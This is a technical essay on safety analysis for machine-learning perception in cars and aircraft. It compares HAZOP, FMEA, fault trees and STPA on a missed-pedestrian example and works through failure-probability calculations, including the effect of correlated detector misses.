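A perception error can also be rated QM in a HARA, which means it requires no special safety measures. In the hands-off driving example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the car mistakes a nearby road for a motorway. This event is rated QM partly because exposure is low, since few roads run so close to a motorway. When severity and controllability are both in class 1, an event is rated QM even if the situation is very common.

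Abbaspour and colleagues continue the analysis under ISO 21448. Their cause tree includes a "latent learning problem" as a possible contributor to the collision. They then derive example requirements that would not have followed from the QM rating alone. The component that checks the road must classify it correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours of driving. It must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must respond within 100 milliseconds by alerting the driver and starting to slow down.

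The two accuracy limits are far apart. If each score leads to one classification, the component makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, while the other limit allows one. Unless the limits measure different things, the 99% limit is redundant, and a developer who tested only for it could release a component that makes far too many errors.

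### HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to examine flows through pipes. A team applies guide words such as "more" and "less" to properties of each flow, such as pressure, and asks what each deviation could cause. Software engineers later adapted the method to flows of data, usually simple values such as a speed. Molloy and McDermid returned to the original guide words because camera images are much richer than single numbers. They dropped "before" and "after", which concern the order of events, and added "intermittent".

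The table gives their interpretation of each guide word, with examples for a pedestrian detector.

| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | A relevant object is missing from the output | The detector omits the person under the umbrella |
| More | Several reported objects do not exist | Reflections in a glass front become a crowd |
| Less | Several real objects are missing | The detector finds two people in a group of five |
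| As well as | One reported object does not exist | A shadow becomes a pedestrian |
| Part of | The detector overlooks one element of the scene | It finds an adult but not the child alongside |
| Other than | The class is wrong | The person becomes a parasol |
| Reverse | A value has the wrong sign | A person walking towards the car seems to walk away |
| Early | Detection comes sooner than necessary | The car brakes for someone still far from the road |
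| Late | Detection comes too late for a safe response | The detector finds the person five metres ahead |
| Intermittent | The object or its class comes and goes | The person vanishes in every third frame |

Molloy and McDermid concede that several of these overlap and might eventually reduce to false positives and false negatives. "Intermittent" is the most useful addition. It covers the failure in the Uber test car that hit a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software kept changing its classification of her and discarded its record of her movement each time. A team that asked only whether the software detected her could have missed that problem.

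The new interpretations also avoid the argument about design intent. The classical meaning of "no" is a complete negation of the design intent, which raises the same question as ISO 26262's definition of malfunctioning behaviour. Molloy and McDermid instead compare the output with the scene. They call a significant difference between the car's internal model and the real world a hazardous internal system state, which the car can enter even when every part is working.

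A deviation is not always dangerous. In one example, a detector misses three people at a crossing, one hidden behind another pedestrian and two partly hidden by trees. The car would arguably still behave safely, because the detector found the person most at risk. In another, a Tesla displays a cloud formation as a crossing truck, which is probably harmless because the false truck disappears as the car moves on. A Tesla that mistakes the moon for an amber traffic light could be more dangerous, since the car might slow down without warning the drivers behind it.

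#### The causes column

The analyst records each deviation in a table with its hazard, driving situation, consequences and causes. Molloy and McDermid work through automatic lane centring. For the deviation "lane markings are not recognised", they list four causes:

- a malfunctioning camera unit
- incorrect interpretation of the camera data
- a camera value that is out of range
- environmental factors that obscure the markings

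This list includes a hardware fault, a perception error and the weather. Molloy and McDermid define the column as "credible malfunctions", so they count the perception error as a malfunction without discussing whether it is one.

"Incorrect interpretation" appears in every row of their lane-centring tables. In the umbrella case, it would add little to the description of the deviation, because a detector that omits a pedestrian has by definition misinterpreted the image. The guide words apply to the detector's output, so the team can complete the table without thinking of an umbrella. To find triggering conditions, the team would also have to apply the guide words to the scene. "Part of", for instance, could prompt someone to ask what might hide part of a person.

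The table is still useful for deriving requirements. For a missing collision warning, Molloy and McDermid suggest having sensors diagnose their own failures or cross-checking one sensor against another. Self-diagnosis would not help in the umbrella case, since the camera has not failed, but a cross-check with radar might.

Their analysis covers one type of sensor at a time and leaves out failures that affect several sensors together. It can also grow very large, because it combines every guide word with every parameter and situation. They propose sharing the work, as civil aircraft makers do, who keep lists of known hazards for standard functions and extend them for new designs. When Airbus gave the A380 steerable landing gear, for example, analysts could add the hazard of landing with the wheels out of line. Car makers could keep a similar list for functions such as lane centring, and each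 could refine it for its own sensors.

### FMEA

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers first list the ways each part of a system can fail, with the cause and effect of each failure. They then rate each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. A detection rating of 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly not detect the failure. Engineers address the failures with the highest risk priority numbers first.

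For a connector that corrodes, warranty returns show how often the failure occurs, and factory records show how reliably an electrical test detects it. The general entry "detector omits a pedestrian" would have a severity of 10, but its occurrence and detection ratings are much harder to choose.

A network does not wear out, so its occurrence rating has to describe how often the triggering condition arises, which here means how often the car meets people its detector can't recognise. The same detector would need a higher rating in rainy Bergen than in dry Seville. Corrosion also depends on climate, but engineers know roughly which conditions cause it. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs an automated car will receive, so a measured failure rate only approximates the rate on the road. The umbrella problem had no occurrence rating until someone discovered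 it.

"Detection" could mean that tests reveal the weakness during development, or that the car registers on the road that it may have missed someone. An analyst should rate these separately because they can differ greatly. For example, a test set without umbrellas would not reveal the weakness, but a car with good radar might still pick up the person.

Suppose the team rates occurrence at 2, because umbrellas at dusk seem rare, and detection at 9, because its tests contain few of them. The risk priority number is 180. If the cars go on sale in a rainy city and the team raises occurrence to 5, the number rises to 450, although the detector is the same.

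#### Burton's metrics

Burton's FMEA-style table for a pedestrian detector pairs each measure against an error with a metric of how well the measure works, and has no occurrence or detection ratings. One measure against misses caused by poor generalisation, as in the umbrella case, is a balanced training set. Its metric is how much of a model of the operational design domain the data cover. For comparison with other sensors, the metric is diagnostic coverage, the proportion of errors of a given kind that the comparison catches.

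A team can measure both figures, which makes them easier to defend than a number from 1 to 10, but neither necessarily reveals that the system misses pedestrians under umbrellas. A domain model that lists rain, dusk and umbrellas separately doesn't require pictures that combine them. Diagnostic coverage has a similar weakness, because a radar comparison that catches 90% of missed pedestrians may catch hardly any of those under umbrellas. Burton wants developers to argue the effectiveness of such measures separately for each class of insufficiency and error, but they can only do that for classes they know about.

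Burton also warns that false negatives may be harder to catch afterward than false positives. Other software can check an object that was wrongly reported, but a missed pedestrian never appears in the list of detected objects. Developers may therefore accept more false positives to get fewer false negatives, if later software can filter out the false positives.

#### Analysing the development process

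Manufacturers also use process FMEA to examine how each step in making a product could go wrong. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, apply this version to machine learning in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, presented in June 2025. They divide development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model, and supply a template with typical failures and remedies.

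The umbrella miss could appear under at least five of these steps.

| Step | Failure in the template | Possible umbrella entry | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | Incomplete request | Nobody asked for umbrellas at dusk in the rain | Define the problem more clearly |
| Collect data | Insufficient data | The team recorded mostly in summer | Sample widely, including rare events |
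| Analyse model | Reliance on one metric | A recall of 99.88% hid the twelve misses | Use several metrics |
| Validate model | Unrepresentative test set | The test images contain too few umbrellas | Test with real-world data |
| Analyse feedback | Lack of feedback | Nobody learns of near misses | Collect outcomes and monitor for change |

This approach avoids the question of whether the detector malfunctioned by attributing failures to the people and tools that produced it. An incomplete data request also resembles an ordinary systematic fault, because someone could have written a better one. But if the team did every step well and the image was ambiguous, the template has no suitable row for the error.

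Schmitt and colleagues keep the standard occurrence and detection ratings. Engineers in a factory that makes thousands of parts a day can count how often a step goes wrong, but a team that trains a few major versions of a detector each year has very few cases to count. The product of the ratings also has no known relationship to the number of pedestrians that the finished detector will miss.

Some of the template's remedies match their failures poorly. For example, it addresses inadequate feature engineering (the preparation of inputs for the model) by documenting every transformation. That would help someone trace the problem later but wouldn't make the features adequate. Schmitt and colleagues leave an applied example to future work, so the template is best used as a checklist for now.

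### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the unwanted event and works down to its causes. For the umbrella case, the top event is "the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path". This happens if the brakes do not respond to a command *or* if no command reaches them. In a car whose camera and radar can each trigger braking, no command is sent if the processor fails *or* if the camera branch *and* the radar branch both miss the pedestrian. The camera branch ends in two basic events, a broken camera and a working detector that misses the pedestrian.

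A camera breaks at a particular time, so a fault tree can include the failure as a basic event. A detector that can't recognise a pedestrian with a large umbrella at dusk in the rain has had that weakness since its release. If the analyst enters the weakness as a basic event, its probability is 1, even though such a pedestrian appears in those conditions only some of the time. A more accurate branch joins the permanent weakness and the triggering condition with an AND gate, but the analyst would need one such branch for each triggering condition, including those that nobody has found.

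Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, avoid the list by combining all conditions into one figure, the probability of misclassification per random input:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, such as an image, and I(x) is 1 if the model misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. Op(x), the operational profile, gives the likelihood of x occurring in use. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the inputs the model misclassifies.

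Suppose 1% of pedestrians carry a large umbrella, and a detector misses half of them but only one in a thousand of the others. It then misses about 0.6% of all pedestrians (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001), and most of those it misses are carrying umbrellas. In a drier place where only one pedestrian in a thousand carries one, the same detector misses about 0.15%. The probability of the basic event therefore depends on where the detector is used, and an analyst can't copy it from one market to another as easily as the failure rate of a resistor.

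Engineers usually state hardware failure rates per hour, but λ is a probability per input, so they have to convert one into the other before combining them. Dong and colleagues also assume that successive inputs are independent, which is a poor assumption for neighbouring camera frames. The *and* between camera and radar raises a similar problem, because two electronic parts may break independently, but both sensors cover the same street and heavy rain can weaken both at once.

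Dong and colleagues build the fault tree from a HAZOP. The team links each cause to its consequences through a chain of intermediate events, then turns the causes into basic events and the consequences into top events. For an underwater vehicle, one of their case studies, the basic events can include types of misclassification as well as propeller failures. The team can then derive a target for the model from the tolerable risk for the whole system, and retrain the model until it meets that target.

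Dong and colleagues say that the calculation should include only misclassifications that matter for safety. Mistaking a red traffic light for green is dangerous, for example, while the opposite error mainly affects performance. They count both errors in their own example to keep it short. A detector that reports the person under the umbrella as a cyclist may also do no harm if the car brakes for both pedestrians and cyclists.

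A fault tree therefore doesn't have to contain a fault. Pai's tree for the missed airport sign also treats a wrong response from working equipment as a basic failure. But a tree that does this doesn't explain why the response was wrong. Developers can have a good measurement of the probability of a basic event called "detector misses pedestrian" and still have no idea what to change.

### STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when a system's controllers fail to keep it within safe limits. The cause may be a component failure, an outside disturbance, or an unexpected interaction between components, so the method does not require a component failure. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as covering hazards under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

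Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, set out five steps. Analysts define the accidents and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, look for scenarios that could cause them, and derive safety requirements. In the umbrella case, the controller is the program that decides whether to brake, and its control action is the brake command. STPA recognises four types of unsafe control action:

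- The controller does not give a command that is needed. The program sends no brake command although a pedestrian is in the car's path.
- The controller gives a command that creates a hazard. The program brakes hard for a shadow while another car follows closely.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The program brakes only when the person is five metres away.
- The command lasts too long or stops too soon. The program releases the brakes because the detector loses the person after half a second.

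The analyst then asks why a sound braking program would send no command. The program acts on its process model, an internal picture of the road, which shows a clear road because the list of objects it received did not include the pedestrian. The program responded correctly to that list, so it has not failed. One possible requirement is that the program must not treat an empty list as proof of a clear road when visibility is poor. In rain at dusk, for example, the car could slow down or wait for the radar to confirm that the road is clear.

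This is an advantage over methods that cover only the detector, since a change in the car's behaviour may reduce the risk from unidentified triggering conditions. Molloy and McDermid also see merit in STPA for the whole vehicle, but they prefer HAZOP for perception because sensors and detectors mainly process information. Qi and colleagues consider STPA arguably more effective for complex systems with learned components. The two positions are compatible, because an analyst can use STPA to identify which missing detections are dangerous and HAZOP to work through the ways the detector's output can be wrong.

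#### Looking inside the model

STPA explanations usually stop at "the detector omitted the pedestrian". Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and in every one the smallest unit of analysis was a whole component. Only two of the papers modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. Qi and colleagues argue that information about failures in operation is normally enough to find the cause when a conventional component fails. The cause of a model's error may instead lie in the data, the training or the architecture, where an analyst who studies only the finished car won't see it.

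DeepSTPA extends the control structure of STPA to include the stages of development, so the analysis treats the people who prepare data and train models as controllers whose actions can be unsafe. It also divides the model into its layers.

They demonstrate DeepSTPA on an emergency brake trained by trial and error using rewards. One unsafe control action during development is an incomplete reward function, such as one that ignores a secondary goal. Inside the model, they consider a convolutional layer, which slides a small window across its input to pick out features. The layer loses detail if the window is too large or moves too many pixels at a time. The umbrella detector could lose detail in the same way if the visible part of a distant person covered only a few pixels. An ordinary STPA would record only that the component produced the wrong output.

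Parts of this analysis fit the method poorly. The step size of a window is a design choice, so calling it an unsafe control action confuses what a controller does with how it was built. One causal scenario for the learned brake is that the model generalises inadequately, which is as uninformative as "incorrect interpretation" in a HAZOP. The analyst also needs a way to show that a particular layer caused a particular error, which a diagram of the layers doesn't provide.

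Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA identifies hazards and causes "comprehensively", while STPA does so "partially". They rated the methods themselves on a short list of attributes, without comparing how many hazards independent teams found with each. They also rate DeepSTPA as slower, more expensive and more difficult. Although they also applied it to an object detector on an underwater vehicle, the paper presents only the braking system, so it gives limited evidence about perception.

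### The methods side by side

| Method | Entry for the umbrella miss | Does it need a fault? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARA | The car does not brake for a pedestrian | By definition, though analysts need not name one | An ASIL does not limit the error rate |
| HAZOP | "No": the pedestrian is missing from the output | No | The cause often repeats the deviation |
| FMEA of the detector | False negative caused by underspecification | No | Occurrence depends on the streets where the car drives |
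| FMEA of the process | Incomplete data request | A step in development must go wrong | Few repetitions from which to estimate ratings |
| Fault tree | A working detector misses the pedestrian | No | The weakness is permanent and the sensors share conditions |
| STPA | The program sends no brake command | No | The analysis stops at the whole detector |
| DeepSTPA | A layer loses detail, or developers choose poor settings | No | Linking a layer or setting to a particular miss |

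A team can combine several of these methods, using a HARA or STPA to establish that a missed pedestrian is dangerous, a HAZOP to list the kinds of miss, and a process FMEA to look for gaps in the data. A fault tree would then show what else has to go wrong before the car hits someone. These methods are unlikely to identify a combination such as dusk, rain and a large umbrella unless someone on the team thinks of it or finds it in test data.

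### Evidence from practitioners

For *Automotive safety and machine learning* (2018), Henriksson, Borg and Englund asked two experts in automotive functional safety how to adapt ISO 26262 to machine learning. The study started from the 34 techniques for software units that Salay and colleagues had reviewed. Of these, 27 are highly recommended at ASIL D, and seven of those need adaptation. The experts answered in writing and then gave interviews of 48 and 30 minutes.

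Both experts wanted requirements to apply to the network's architecture and training rather than to the finished network. They saw little point in understanding individual connections. They cared more about how strongly a small disturbance changes the network's output than about whether tests exercise every branch. They wanted tests that reveal when a model is uncertain or outside the conditions it was trained for.

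Henriksson and colleagues asked only two people, and about software development techniques rather than hazard analysis, but the pair's advice still supports analysing the development process, as Schmitt and colleagues later did. More recent support comes from the industry experts interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* in 2025. The problems they considered most damaging were systematic mislabelling, vague instructions and missing edge cases, which all arise before training begins. A process FMEA has a separate row for each of these problems, whereas a HARA would record all three as the same missing brake command.

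## Calculating when perception errors become a safety failure

A hazard analysis can establish that a car must brake for a pedestrian or a stopped vehicle, but developers also need to find out how many wrong frames from the detector it takes to suppress a brake command, and how often that many occur together.

### From single frames to patterns

A tracker usually sits between the detector and the braking program, following each object from frame to frame and predicting where it will be next. If the detector misses a car in one frame, the tracker keeps the car at its predicted position, and the brakes stay on. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) therefore lets testers leave a single missed frame out of the count of false negatives if they can prove it is irrelevant to the driving task. As a result, two teams can report different numbers of false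 negatives for the same detector.

The checklist raises a similar problem with delays. Testers may timestamp each detection with the time the sensor recorded the scene, which leaves computing time out of the measured delay. A detector that needs half a second per frame would then look as fast as one that needs a twentieth of a second.

The timing of missed detections can matter more than their number. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle, varying how often perception detected that vehicle and how long the gaps between detections lasted. More frequent detection reduced collisions, but the length of the gaps had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

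Suppose two detectors run at ten frames a second and each misses the car ahead in 20 frames out of 100, so both have a recall of 80%. The first misses every fifth frame, and the tracker easily fills each gap. The second misses 20 frames in a row, so the vehicle using it drives for two seconds without detecting the car ahead.

### The stopped-car scenario

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines the dangerous patterns formally. A misperception is any frame in which the output differs from the truth. A hazardous misperception pattern consists of a driving scenario in which the wrong behaviour leads to a crash, and the sequences of misperceptions that would cause that behaviour. For a car waiting to turn left, the misperceptions might be a series of frames in which the detector misses an oncoming vehicle. Missing a vehicle that is far away may be harmless, in which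 case it isn't part of a hazardous pattern.

In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that processes ten frames a second. The tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. Normally the car brakes gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stops four metres behind the vehicle. In an emergency it can brake at 2.86 m/s².

Salay and colleagues used equations of motion and simulation to find the shortest interruption of braking that makes a crash unavoidable. The worst point for an interruption is 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle, when the car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. If the tracker loses the vehicle there, the driving program's list shows no vehicle ahead, and the program may accelerate the car at up to 3.02 m/s². After 0.48 seconds the car is travelling at about 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and emergency braking needs almost all of that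 distance.

At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is about five frames. The system loses track of the vehicle after nine misses, and five more lead to the crash, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same figures and treats a missed car as hazardous only if it lies within a defined region of the image.

The limit of 14 depends on the whole car. With a tracker that waited for 15 misses before dropping an object, the same detector could miss 19 frames without causing a crash. But that tracker would keep the car braking longer for an object that was never there.

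#### From the pattern to a crash rate

Salay and colleagues calculate the probability of a crash as a product of three factors:

- the probability that the car is approaching a stopped vehicle
- the probability of at least 14 misses during such an approach
- the probability that 14 misses end in a crash

The calculation sets the last factor to 1, which is cautious. For example, it counts two separate runs of nine misses as a crash, although they would be harmless because the tracker compensates.

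For the second factor, they tested the detector on frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset recorded around Karlsruhe. They separated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, from all others. To allow for the limited number of frames, they replaced each measured miss rate with an upper bound at 99% confidence. A gentle stop from 40 km/h takes about 55 frames, so they used the binomial formula to calculate the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames.

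| Scene | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper bound | Probability of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the calculated risk is about one dangerous approach in 10,000. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of that risk, although the detector's measured miss rate was lower there. The calculation uses an upper bound on the miss rate, and the bound for crowded scenes is high because the sample was small, with three misses in 67 frames. Using the measured rate of 4.5% instead would make the crowded figure about 20,000 times smaller. Crowded scenes therefore appear dangerous mostly because too few frames were tested, and the developers could reduce the calculated risk considerably by testing more.

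Finally, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped vehicle at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart. This gives a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At that rate, a car that processes 36,000 frames an hour could crash about once every 126 hours, or every 5,000 kilometres, which no manufacturer would accept. The figure is an illustrative upper bound, and most of its assumptions are pessimistic, but the assumption that each miss is independent of the others is optimistic.

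### How a deterministic model can have a failure probability

A trained detector always gives the same output for the same input, so its probability of error on any particular image is either 0 or 1. The binomial formula and the miss rate, however, both treat errors as random.

The randomness in the detector's errors comes from the images it receives. Suppose a program reads dice from photographs, and its only error is that it always mistakes a six for a five. The program is deterministic, but with a fair die it is wrong on one throw in six on average. With a die loaded so that half of all throws are sixes, the same program is wrong half the time.

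Pai writes this as a weighted sum over all possible inputs:

P(wrong answer) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

This is the integral Dong and colleagues use in fault trees, written as a sum. The first factor describes the model and is 1 for inputs the model gets wrong, while the second is the probability of each input and describes the model's environment.

An engineer can therefore call a perception error systematic and still estimate the probability that it will occur in a future encounter. Once the camera has recorded the person under the umbrella, running the detector again on the same image cannot correct the error, but running it on a new image taken two metres closer might.

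### Burton's acceptance condition

Burton uses the same idea to state when a learned system is acceptably safe. Let A(i) mean that input i meets the assumptions under which the system has to work, for example that the lens is clean and the pedestrian is within 50 metres. Let G(i) mean that the system's output for that input meets its safety guarantees. Ideally, G would hold for every input for which A holds, but nobody can prove this for all possible inputs. Burton therefore asks for a high enough probability:

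(Σ P(i) over inputs where A and G hold) / (Σ P(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the system meets its guarantees. It corresponds to an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448, but it limits errors per input rather than accidents per kilometre.

Developers can't calculate the left-hand side, because they don't know P(i) for every input. They use a measured failure rate instead:

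λ = (tested inputs where A holds but G does not) / (tested inputs where A holds)

The system passes if 1 − λ is greater than AC. This version counts every test input equally, however often such inputs occur on the road.

A detector can pass a test but fail too often in use if the test images don't match the conditions it will face. Suppose it fails on 9 of 9,000 daytime images and on 50 of 1,000 images taken at dusk. Its measured failure rate is 59 in 10,000, or 0.59%, so it passes if AC is 0.99. But if the cars do 30% of their driving at dusk, the failure rate in use is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5%, or 1.57%, and the detector should have failed the test.

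Burton recommends choosing some test inputs that reflect the expected conditions and others that are likely to expose errors, such as edge cases. These aims conflict if developers calculate one failure rate from all the images, because having many edge cases in the test set inflates the rate. Developers can avoid this by testing each condition separately and weighting each result by how often the condition occurs, as Salay and colleagues do with crowded scenes. This works only for conditions that developers have identified and whose frequency they know.

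### Pai's aircraft braking example

Pai starts with a safety limit for an aircraft function that alerts pilots to "No Entry" signs, and derives from it how many images the detector may miss. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the alert is an additional safeguard and its malfunction counts as a minor failure condition. US guidance allows a minor failure condition an average probability of 0.001 per flight hour.

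The fault tree for the alert allocates 0.0004 per flight to signs that the learned component fails to confirm. For comparison, 0.001 per hour is 0.004 over the average four-hour flight that Pai assumes. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the allocation to 0.0002. Pai states this limit per flight, but the halving makes it in effect a limit per sign.

#### Twelve images and six detections

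The component has to confirm a sign early enough for the aircraft to stop. Pai takes the figures from an earlier study of the same system: a taxiing speed of 15.43 m/s, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² and a detection distance of 85 metres. The aircraft travels about 66 metres while the pilot reacts and brakes. It covers the other 19 metres in about 1.2 seconds, which is enough time for twelve images at roughly ten a second.

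The software confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the twelve images are misses. For p = 0.1, the terms are:

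| Misses | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ | 0.0000032 |
| 9 to 12 | sum of the last four terms | 0.0000002 |
| Total | | 0.0000502 |

The total is about a quarter of the permitted 0.0002. It reaches the limit at p = 0.124, and Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin. If the assumptions hold, the alert can miss only one sign in 20,000 even though the detector misses one image in ten.

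The miss probability that the formula allows depends heavily on the threshold. It is about 17% if the software requires five detections and about 8% if it requires seven. (Pai reads slightly higher values from a graph.) A lower threshold is easier to meet but makes false alarms more likely. Pai leaves false positives out of the calculation and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

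#### The assumptions

The formula requires a fixed number of images, two possible outcomes for each, the same miss probability in every image, and independent misses. Pai also assumes that the camera works, the data is uncorrupted, and nothing in the scene resembles the sign.

The fixed number and the two outcomes follow from the design. The assumption of a constant probability is more doubtful. Pai argues that all the images come from the same process and therefore have the same distribution, but the aircraft gets closer to the sign with every image. A detector will probably miss a sign more often at 85 metres than at 66.

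Pai concedes that the misses are not independent, because successive images of one sign are closely related.

#### Turning the limit into a test

Pai requires a recall of at least 0.9 on test images, and then calculates how many images are needed to trust the measurement. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value, gives the number:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

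Pai sets ε, the tolerated difference between the measured and true rates, to 0.012, half the distance between the chosen 0.1 and the limit of 0.124. The permitted probability δ of a larger difference is 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent images.

Twelve images of one sign are not independent. If developers count only one image from each approach, they need 26,393 approaches. Testing the limit of 0.0002 directly, at a similar level of confidence, would take about 34,500 approaches without a failure. The calculation per image then saves rather little testing, although it gives developers a target before they have a finished system.

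One of Pai's other requirements is hard to reconcile with the threshold. It limits the share of misses among the twelve images to 0.187, which permits two misses, even though the software tolerates six. A detector with a miss probability of exactly 0.1 would exceed that limit in about one approach out of nine. The limit makes more sense as an average over many approaches, but then it is looser than the requirement of 0.1.

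### What correlated misses do to the calculation

With a miss rate of 5% and independent misses, the probability that a detector misses an object in all nine given frames is 0.05⁹, or about 2 in a trillion. If the misses are fully correlated, so that a detector that misses an object once always does, the probability is 5%. The two results differ by a factor of about 26 billion, though recall is 95% in both cases.

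Most detectors will lie between these extremes. In a simple model, a detector misses 5% of frames overall, and after a miss it misses the next frame with probability r. The probability of nine misses in a row is then 0.05 × r⁸, and the probability of fourteen is 0.05 × r¹³, so both rise steeply as r increases.

| Probability of another miss after a miss | Nine in a row | Fourteen in a row |
|---|---|---|
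| 5% (independent) | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 50% | 0.0002 | 0.000006 |
| 90% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 5% | 5% |

Even a moderate tendency to repeat a miss makes the result for independent misses useless.

*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) treats missed detections in nearby frames as highly correlated, since they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In one example from the KITTI data, a lidar detector loses a distant car for three frames. Probable causes include the distance and a black surface that absorbed the laser light.

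The paper uses this case to show how a tracker can wrongly conclude that a car is absent. Suppose the tracker assigns a probability of 99.9% to the car's existence and assumes that the detector misses it in 5% of frames, independently. After three misses, the tracker's estimate of the probability that the car is still there falls to 0.11. If the tracker allows for an object to become undetectable for a while, the estimate is 0.875. The independence assumption can therefore do harm on the road as well as in a safety calculation, because a tracker that relies on it discards a real car too early.

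Motro and Ghosh tested this change on 281 vehicles. The overall tracking score rose from 73.4 to 74.7 with a lightweight detector, but only from 86.4 to 86.6 with a stronger one. They suggest that few unexplained misses remained with the stronger detector, partly because their tracker already accounted for objects hidden behind others. That is mildly encouraging, but a sample of 281 vehicles is too small to show whether a detector misses one car in 10,000 for a second and a half.

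None of these studies reports a measured correlation between misses in successive frames. Salay and colleagues took their miss rates from individual frames, and those rates cannot show whether misses cluster. Developers could measure clustering on recorded drives by counting how often one miss follows another and timing each run of misses.

#### Mixed causes

Salay and colleagues recognise that the cause of the misses determines whether it is reasonable to assume they are independent. They argue that if rain disturbs the position measurements, each error may be independent of the last, but if the reflective surface of another car causes the errors, the errors continue for as long as that car is in view. They accept the independence assumption for typical cars and reject it for unusual ones.

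A few unusual cars can account for most of the risk. Suppose the detector misses a typical stopped car in 5% of frames, independently from frame to frame. But one stopped car in a thousand is unusual, and the detector misses it in every frame. Including the unusual cars raises the average miss rate only from 5% to 5.1%. For typical cars, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is about 4 in 10 million. With the unusual cars included, it is about 1 in 1,000, more than 2,000 times as high.

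The person under the umbrella is a similar case to the unusual car. If the detector cannot recognise anyone with that outline, it will miss the person in nearly every frame, and neither a tracker nor a rule that requires six detections out of twelve will help.

#### Pai's defence of the assumption

Pai argues that the independence assumption is acceptable for setting requirements but not for verifying them, so developers have to test the finished component on realistic, correlated images. Pai adds that random misses lie between the best case, in which the model is always right, and the worst, in which it is consistently wrong. Any component that meets the derived requirements should therefore meet the safety objective.

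This conclusion doesn't follow from the per-image requirements. As with the stop signs, a detector could meet them by always finding 90% of the signs and never finding the rest. It would then fail to confirm one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai's list also limits the whole component's failure rate to 0.0002, and testing against that limit would expose the problem. But the test has to use complete approaches to many different signs, so the per-image limit is at best an intermediate target.

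### Unknown conditions and rare events

Developers know the distribution of inputs only approximately, and it can change after they measure a failure rate. Pai notes that the miss probability is constant only while that distribution stays the same, and that it may drift over the years. If an airport replaced its painted signs with illuminated ones, even a carefully measured rate could become out of date.

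Rare conditions are hard to catch in testing even if the distribution stays the same. Suppose some combination of light and weather always makes a detector fail and occurs in one approach out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 approaches has a 90% chance of missing it. A fleet that makes a million approaches a day would encounter it about ten times daily.

A margin for statistical error covers part of this uncertainty. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) recommends that analysts base a hazard analysis on a bound on the error rate for new inputs, which is higher and therefore safer than the raw error rate from a test. Salay and colleagues use upper bounds in a similar way, as does Pai with the tolerance of 0.012. Such bounds assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the images in use. If the developers never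 photographed umbrellas at dusk, a wider margin does not compensate for the missing images in any principled way.

Dong and colleagues try to learn more from each labelled image by estimating how often small changes to it would make the model misclassify it. They then weight these estimates by how likely such images are in operation. The method relies on the observation that, in common image collections, images of different classes always differ by more than a certain minimum, so an image that differs very little from a labelled one should have the same label. It can reveal weaknesses close to the labelled images, but it doesn't test scenes unlike any of them.

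Unknown scenarios cause a similar gap at the vehicle level. Salay and colleagues reserve part of the permitted risk for crashes that match none of the patterns on their list. They suggest that developers could base the size of this reserve on the 0.6% of reported light-vehicle crashes that a US catalogue of crash scenarios does not cover. That assumes automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers. A detector that cannot recognise certain pedestrians may well cause kinds of crash that are rare in the catalogue.

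### Aviation guidance on performance targets

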